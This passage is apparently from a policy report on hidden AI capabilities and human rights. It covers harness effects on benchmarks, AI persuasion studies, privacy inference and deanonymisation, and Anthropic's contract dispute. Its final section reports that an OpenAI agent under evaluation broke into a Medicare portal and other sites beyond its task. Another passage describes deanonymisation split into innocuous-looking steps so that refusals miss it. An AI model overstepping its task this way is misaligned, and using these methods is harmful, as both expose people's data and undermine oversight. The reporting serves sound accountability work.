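To calculate it, a researcher takes a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and measures its score with and without the enhancement. The researcher then estimates *C′*, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is *C′* ÷ *C*. For example, suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and a web browser adds 7 points. Then

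compute-equivalent gain = 10^(7/10) ≈ 5.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training computation as a lower bound on the gain. Where they found no such pair, they sometimes drew a straight line through the few scores available. Most of the estimated gains were above a factor of 5, and some were above a factor of 20.

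| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
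| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

The low cost of these improvements may matter more than the size of the gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took about $50 million worth of computation, which very few organisations can afford. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and prompting needed none in advance. Many people can therefore make a leading model more capable, and the developer won't know who most of them are.

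The individual figures are less reliable, partly because researchers who invent an enhancement tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training, which would probably be better at nearly everything. The measure also exaggerates gains on benchmarks where extra training helps little. If a tenfold increase in computation added only 2 points, the web browser's 7 points would count as a gain of more than 3,000. Something like this happened with the scientific papers, where the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark when the researchers added majority voting. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausible.

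A single multiplier can also mislead because the gain can depend on the size of the model, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows by using the same measure to compare training algorithms. Chain of thought, for example, usually helped larger models more.

Compute-equivalent gain cannot measure a wholly new ability, which is its most serious limitation for human rights harms. Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting system could plan and run chemical experiments. A language model on its own can't operate the equipment however much it is trained, so there is no *C′* to estimate. Adding web search to the photograph model was the same kind of enhancement, because it gave the model information that no amount of training on older data could have supplied.

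The evidence is also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements in the review date from 2022 and 2023. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic, an AI developer, that enhancements were adding a further threefold improvement in efficiency every year.

### What harness studies found in 2026

More recent studies keep the model fixed and change only the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems in SWE-agent, a harness built for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. SWE-agent's specialization probably explains part of the gap, but public harnesses differ in so many ways that these comparisons can't show which part of the harness made the difference.

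*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports much smaller effects. It compares seven models in up to three coding harnesses, repeating the runs to separate harness effects from ordinary variation. No harness was consistently best. On the larger set of tasks, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three models 36 long AI research tasks in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in every setting. The harness mainly affected how much a model's results varied between runs. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

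These findings can be reconciled, because competent harnesses seem to give similar results, while one that suits a model badly can lower its score by dozens of points. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT on a command-line benchmark in one harness but lost in three others, by as much as 30 points. The outcome often depended on whether the harness returned an error message that the model could use to correct itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, concludes that a minimal harness with well-chosen functions can do nearly as well as an elaborate one.

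Weaker models tend to gain more from a better harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of advanced coding harnesses over a very simple one mostly shrinks as the models improve, though not smoothly in every model family. In an extreme case, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model had to work out what people in short stories know, believe or want, such as where Ben will look for his keys if Anna moved them while he was out. Each strong model saw 195 solved examples. The best harness raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 on 3,900 questions, with no retraining.

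Qian and colleagues found that most of GPT-5.4-mini's improvement came from moving the reasoning into ordinary code, sending each kind of question to its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model became much better at understanding people. On one of the four benchmarks, the strong models found fixed rules that were enough to produce the answers. The system improved enormously on these tests, but the same harness might be useless for a real quarrel between flatmates.

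A harness can also change how reliably a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewing step, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. Another model showed no clear effect. The sample was too small to establish firmly that harness effects differ between models. Still, a bank that relied on a compliance test from a different harness would be putting its customers at risk.

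### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best-known harness comparison of 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by making moves. People can solve all the games, and a model's score reflects how few actions it needs compared with a human player. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, both published on the same day in September 2026.

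ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for all developers' models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
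|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so it is fairest to compare scores within a row, where the effort setting is the same. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, and by even more at lower settings. Astra scored much higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. In the Standard harness, extra computation generally helped, although low effort did worse than none. The best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

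OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. OpenAI investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

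The comparison shows that a competent outside tester using a sensible, published harness could have underestimated Astra by a wide margin. Solving the games also required a better model, since the adapter supplied memory but no solutions. Sol, with much the same kind of memory, scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made it. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

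Whether this counts as a capability overhang is debatable. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT, so it already knew that they helped. Only people who relied on the Standard score did not know. The Standard harness is also reasonable, because identical conditions make it possible to compare developers. But a benchmark designed to rank models fairly may be a bad way to find out the most that one of them can do.

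### Political persuasion

The same kinds of enhancement that make models better at puzzle games also make them better at changing people's political opinions. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and Article 25 protects the right to vote and take part in public affairs. The UN Human Rights Committee's 1996 guidance on Article 25 adds that voters should be able to form their opinions free of manipulative interference. Persuasion alone violates neither article, because free expression protects argument, including bad argument. The difficult cases involve deception, such as when a voter receives a flood of false claims from a system they mistake for a person.

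Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a set of political statements, talked by text with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for, across a total of 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

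Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI's further training therefore made more difference than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to make, and users didn't have to do anything.

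The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no significant effect. It worked better to have the chat model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and let a *reward model* pick one. The reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. This method increased persuasiveness by an average of 2.3 points for the open models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The large commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the reward model less to choose from.

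Prompting made models more persuasive without further training. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while an instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27% more. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

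When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. This is slightly reassuring about how the models persuade, but voters still hear the false claims.

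Later experimenters, or campaigns, could use these results to decide what to try. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up first released in June 2026, gave newer models the same instruction to concentrate on information and compared them with human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The models changed opinions by 4.6 to 6 points more than the debaters did, depending on how the researchers combined the data. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

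When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage over coached debaters and only tied with them. Without those limits, it sent almost 300 words within a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Much of this superhuman ability therefore comes from the system around the model, and whoever designs the chat interface can remove it.

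The AI also had an advantage when participants decided whether to donate real money. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased average donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking with strangers. Few voters will listen to a 14-minute argument about policy without being paid, though some already bring up politics with chatbots unprompted. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations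 would sustain the effect, and that matters far more to an election than the result of any single conversation.

### Has the overhang shrunk?

There is a good argument that the overhang has shrunk since Clark described it in 2023. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's many attempts at a problem and makes the successful approaches more likely. This training does in advance much of what users used to do through repeated attempts. Suppose it raises a model's success rate on a task from 5% to 80%. Before the training, making fifty independent attempts instead of one would have raised the chance of at least one success by 87 percentage points. After it, the gain is only 20 points. Users could spend far more computation on each answer, but the highest settings are already expensive, and the result might only match what next year's model does cheaply.

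Some of the evidence supports this. Advanced harnesses help strong coding models less than weak ones, and the persuasion reward model did little for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability and mainly makes a model's existing good reasoning more likely to appear. They also drew out dormant ability directly. They measured how post-training changed a small model's internal activity, converted that difference to suit a larger model without post-training, and added it to the larger model's activity. This raised the larger model's score on a maths benchmark from 61.1% to 71.3%.

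That experiment supports both sides, however. The maths ability was already there, as the argument requires, but the developer's own post-training had brought the larger model only to 67.8%, so it had not brought out all of that ability even in maths, where answers are easy to check. Training does not necessarily give a model all the benefits of a scaffold either. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size still performed worse than it when working without the scaffold, though larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap.

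The argument is weakest for messy tasks with no reliable checker. Software can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but not whether a reply to a lonely teenager was good for her. That may take months to become clear, and even the clinicians in OpenAI's study often disagreed about such replies. Developers can train on human ratings instead, but people gave a thumbs-up to the flattering version of GPT-4o. When a model does badly at such a task, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found a way to train or equip it properly.

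A cautious approach is to assume that a model could do as well on a messy task as it does on the most similar task with a checker. This gives a rough upper limit on the hidden ability, provided somebody can judge which tasks are similar. The limit can also change when somebody builds a new checker. For example, persuasion looked like a messy task until researchers surveyed enough people before and after their conversations to train a reward model. Using that reward model made a small open model about 50% more persuasive.

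## How do added tools and autonomy turn a chat model into a threat to privacy?

Researchers have measured how much language models can find out about people from text alone, with a web search, and with thousands of profiles to compare. These studies can show how each addition to a model affects the right to privacy. The most recent addition is autonomy. In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, got into an Australian government health portal although nobody had asked it to.

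### Personal details in ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models infer personal details that a text doesn't state. In its introductory example, a forum user complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer comes from Melbourne, where drivers often make this turn. The models had no search engine or other tools, only a person's comments and a request to guess.

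The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to write about their lives. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could work out about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments.

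GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on income (62.5%). Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model needs about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers need. Their own labelling took about 112 hours, so at that ratio a model would need about 28 minutes.

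The 85.5% measures agreement with human readers rather than with the facts, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were right. The researchers also scored only attributes they felt at least "quite certain" about, so the study can't show how often a model invents an income for someone whose posts contain no clue. But it is good evidence that GPT-4 made it cheap to infer personal attributes for everyone on a forum, which a careful reader could already do for one person.

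Anonymising the text gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool removed place names, ages, organisations and dates, GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The models rarely refused to guess. Google's refused most often, at 10.7%, but many of those refusals were for comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

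A deployer could also turn a chatbot into an interviewer by changing only its instructions. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be an engaging companion and to secretly find out where its users lived and their age and sex. The users were played by other copies of GPT-4, which were given invented lives and told not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

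The Reddit users in the main test were exposed without using a language model. They wrote their comments years before GPT-4 existed, when the only realistic threat was someone willing to spend hours reading through them. For some people, this exposure is dangerous. Someone who has fled a country and criticises its government under a pseudonym may reveal their birthplace by mentioning a childhood dish and their current home by mentioning a bus route. The right to seek asylum, in Article 14 of the Universal Declaration, protects a refugee much less if that government can find them. If the refugee stops posting, their freedom of expression is also reduced.

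Developers could have tested for this before release. Ready-made tests existed because computer scientists had run yearly competitions since 2013 in guessing writers' attributes, mostly age and gender. After October 2023, the largest developers also had direct notice. Staab and colleagues shared all their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing, and warned in the paper that someone could combine the inferred attributes with public records to identify the person.

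### Locating a photograph

Later models could also interpret images. In April 2025, news reports described people asking OpenAI's o3 where photographs were taken. Like the invented model in the café example, o3 could combine small details in a picture with a web search.

Such reports are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, because people share a surprising success more readily than a wrong guess. To measure the success rate, a tester needs photographs with known locations that aren't already online with a caption, and has to record every miss and how far off it was.

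Identifying just the country where a photograph was taken may endanger a dissident whose government believes she never left, and the average error in kilometres would not reveal that danger. Passers-by in the background are also at risk, even though they neither took nor uploaded the photograph.

Long before 2025, investigators worked out by hand where photographs were taken, and people played online games based entirely on doing so. A developer adding image reasoning and search to a model could therefore have tested the model on the same kind of photograph with search turned on.

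### From a description to a name

Knowing that a forum user is a nurse in Melbourne with two children isn't enough to identify her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether models with web search and a harness could use such details to find a person's name. Deanonymisation means connecting a pseudonymous account to a real identity, or to another account belonging to the same person.

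*Recall* is the share of findable people whom the system identifies, and *precision* is the share of its answers that are right. A system that names only one person in a thousand, and gets that one right, has 100% precision but very low recall.

For ethical reasons, the researchers mostly worked with people who had not hidden their identities. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67% recall) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

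They made one exception, for a set of interviews whose participants another researcher, Li, had already tried to identify. Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask 125 scientists about their work, and had published the transcripts with some details removed. Among 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as Lermen and colleagues could tell from checking the matches by hand. Agreeing to an interview about AI had exposed these scientists. Anthropic was among the companies that had received the 2023 findings on how much a reader can infer from text after obvious details are removed.

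The researchers then built a system to match large sets of profiles against one another, and compared it with an older method from a well-known 2008 attack, in which Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The older method needs structured data, such as lists of ratings, whereas a language model can work from rambling comments.

| Matching task | Candidate profiles | Older method: recall | Language models: recall at 99% precision |
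|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| The same person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| The same person's Reddit posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

The system produced the low figure for the film forums using only people's opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. When the required precision fell to 90%, recall was 3.1% for users with one such film and 48.1% for those with ten or more. People who post more are much easier to find, even when they post only about films.

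Setting the model to reason for longer also raised recall at 99% precision, from 36.0% to 45.1% on the LinkedIn task and from 1.4% to about 2.8% on the film task.

#### How often would the names be wrong?

The figures in the table assume that every person has a match somewhere in the candidate profiles. Outside a test, many don't, and the system may name somebody anyway. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, and only 100 of their owners appear in the set of profiles. The system finds 45 of the 100. If it also names someone for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, that makes 99 wrong names:

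precision = 45 ÷ (45 + 99) ≈ 31%.

More than two thirds of the people it names would then be misidentified, even though a 1% error rate sounds small. They might face a police visit or abuse from a stranger. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects reputation as well as privacy.

Lermen and colleagues examined this problem with simpler versions of their Reddit system. They report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one account in 10,000 has a match, but that claim needs more evidence than they had. Out of a million accounts, 100 would have a match. At 9% recall the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong name in the whole million. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, the true error rate could be as high as 600 in a million at 95% confidence,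 and then fewer than 2% of the names it gave would be right. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

The recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay hidden, because the people in the test had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison with the older method is more reliable, because both methods were tested on the same people. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, but the people who wrote them would still be exposed.

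The people with most to lose include whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse who ask for advice under a pseudonym, which is part of their freedom of expression. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block attacks that unmask them, because the system divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, and each request looks like ordinary office work. A test that counts how often a model refuses a direct request to unmask someone would therefore miss these attacks.

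### Why harmless facts add up

The aggregation argument holds that facts which are harmless separately can be harmful together, and that AI makes this worse by making it cheap to join them. The first half is a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a city of a million people in which one resident in 50 works at a hospital, one in 20 sings in a choir, one in 40 has twins and one in 25 has recently arrived from abroad. If these facts are independent, the number of people to whom all four apply is

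1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/40 × 1/25 = 1.

More than one person would probably fit, because real facts overlap (hospitals recruit abroad, for example), but a fifth or sixth fact would usually identify the person. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans, and that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone records.

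Language models have lowered the cost of identifying people. If an investigator needs three hours at $50 an hour to identify one person, identifying 100,000 people costs $15 million. At $4 per person, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid, it costs $400,000. Many people were safe mainly because nobody would spend $150 to identify them. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and think it has gone.

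Joining public facts can reduce a person's privacy even when none of the facts is secret. The nurse told her choir about the concert and the parents' forum about her twins, and neither group could have used what it knew to wait outside her house. The objection that joining facts creates no new ones, so nobody loses any privacy, has more force when the facts concern public power. Journalists also join scattered records, for example to show that a minister owns a company, and easier methods help them too.

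### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The argument became a matter of government policy in early 2026. Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In January the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions.

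Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the first exclusion with the aggregation argument. He noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged that this raises privacy concerns. He argued that AI could turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He wrote that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up.

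Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department's chief technology officer thought a further restriction unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policies already forbid such surveillance, beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports.

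The government also argued on principle that the president and the department, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces may use a product they have bought. The department also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

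Parnell and Amodei may both have been right about the law, because they seem to have meant different things by "surveillance". If the word covers only what the law forbids, the government can sincerely promise not to do it and still buy location records and have a model analyse them. Amodei described this case, and a contract for "all lawful purposes" would allow it. The government could have answered him most directly by saying whether it would use AI on purchased records of Americans.

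The dispute was about permission, and it is not evidence that the department had used Claude to watch Americans. Amodei wrote that the department and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, and that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exclusions had not held this work back.

His exclusion was also narrower than the right to privacy. Anthropic supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the exclusion did not protect people outside the United States, although Article 17 does not distinguish by nationality. The US government has long disputed that the covenant binds it outside its territory.

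Other rights depend on privacy. For example, a purchased record of which phones were in a square on a Saturday afternoon is close to a list of who attended the demonstration there. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly, but people who expect to end up on such a list may stay at home, whether or not they have ever used Claude.

When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The courts split over the declarations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the first was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes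 her as writing that "the broad measures imposed on Anthropic were illegal and baseless".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second declaration. The law behind it defines a supply-chain risk more broadly and, in the majority's reading, doesn't require the supplier to intend harm. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, but the exclusion still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

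These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they do not resolve the surveillance question. EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, welcomed neither side's solution. It argues that Congress should have protected privacy by law, and that people now depend on "the whims of private companies" in closed negotiations. This seems right even if one agrees with Anthropic's exclusions, because another developer can sign the contract that Anthropic refused.

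### An agent in the Medicare portal

In all these cases, a person or an agency decides to find something out about people, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent went after restricted data that nobody had told it to get. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public medical data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages the government gave to parliament.

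The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the Australian government that the company's review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. If that is correct, the agent broke into a health agency's computer but did not violate any patient's privacy. That assurance comes from the company responsible for the agent, and the government has been conducting its own review.

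| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team notices the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal |
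| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It found the incident only because it was searching old records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. The Australian government took nine more days after the email to tell the prime minister's office.

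At the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This may be the most important thing the hearing established, because it means that a lack of complaints from website owners is weak evidence that agents rarely break in. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites, and said it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

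KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon, when asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Anthropic's head of safeguards, also relying on his company's own records, told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

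Autonomy changed the kind of warning a developer could look for. A developer that fears stalkers can watch for requests to find a woman's address, but the request to research medical spending looked harmless and was. The danger came from the steps the agent took when the public figures weren't enough. OpenAI could have watched those steps as they happened. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet improperly, and that this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have expected a break-in before June, since the attack on Hugging Face came a month later.

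The model was also unreleased, so waiting for a safe release would not have protected anyone. The evaluation created the risk by giving an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet. The people at risk were those whose information government agencies hold, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. Patients who stop trusting a national health scheme can't easily withdraw from it, but they can keep things from their doctors, and then they lose health care as well as privacy.

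The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and that it would support a legal duty to report them. Such a duty would shorten the second delay in the Medicare case, between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would shorten the first only if developers also had to monitor their agents.

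## Are these harms unforeseeable, or were they not looked for?

A company whose product has harmed someone may say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. For general-purpose models, the argument for this claim has two premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: When a developer releases a model, nobody knows all the uses that people will find for it.

Premise 2: Nobody knows all of the model's capabilities either, and tools, scaffolding and further training keep adding to them.

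Conclusion: Nobody can list in advance every harm that the model will cause.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since even OpenAI was surprised by how many people brought their private troubles to ChatGPT. The conclusion also follows, because a harm arises when somebody uses a capability in a particular setting, and a list of harms can't be complete unless all the capabilities and settings are known. But the company needs a stronger conclusion, that nobody could have foreseen this particular harm, and the premises don't support it. A town can't list every fire it will have in the next ten years, but if a nightclub owner locks the emergency exits, deaths in a fire there are foreseeable.

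### Four situations

Suppose that a violent man uses the photograph model to find the woman from the café, and the company says that this was hard to foresee. It could mean any of these:

- *Nobody could have known.* The model found the street from the shadows on a wall, which no person or earlier model had ever managed, and it needed a tool that somebody invented after the release.
- *The company knew the kind of harm but not its form.* It knew that photographs can give away addresses, and it tested house numbers and street signs, but it didn't think of the colours of trams.
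- *A search would have found it.* The company never asked the model where a photograph was taken. An afternoon with fifty holiday snaps would have been enough.
- *The company foresaw it and went ahead.* A tester reported the problem, and the company launched anyway because customers liked identifying beaches.

The company is blameless for what it did before the release only in the shadows case, and even then it has to act once it learns what happened. If it knew the kind of harm, people can ask whether it tried enough variations. If it never looked for harms, it is at fault for not looking. If it knew about the harm and released the system anyway, it has to defend that decision.

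Real harms are often partly unforeseeable and partly not looked for. OpenAI knew about this kind of harm when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but had not tested for this form of it. A search would have found that models could infer personal details from ordinary posts, because ready-made tests existed.

Harms seem easier to foresee in hindsight than they were, because the clue that pointed to the harm now stands out from the many that led nowhere. Judging fairly whether a company could have foreseen a harm therefore requires evidence from before it occurred, such as a published warning, an earlier incident or a ready-made test, and a rough idea of how much time and money a search would have taken. It usually takes internal records to tell whether the company never looked for the harm or knew about it and went ahead anyway, and outsiders seldom see those records.

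### Do abilities appear without warning?

Premise 2 would be strongest if models acquired abilities suddenly, and two papers from 2022 argued that they sometimes do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al.) contrasted the predictable overall performance of large models with their unpredictable specific skills. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) collected examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones did not, and called these abilities emergent.

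According to an explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, language models learn by predicting text, and they improve at this smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters. Performance on a single task can improve much less smoothly. For example, models were poor at adding three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, then suddenly became good at it.

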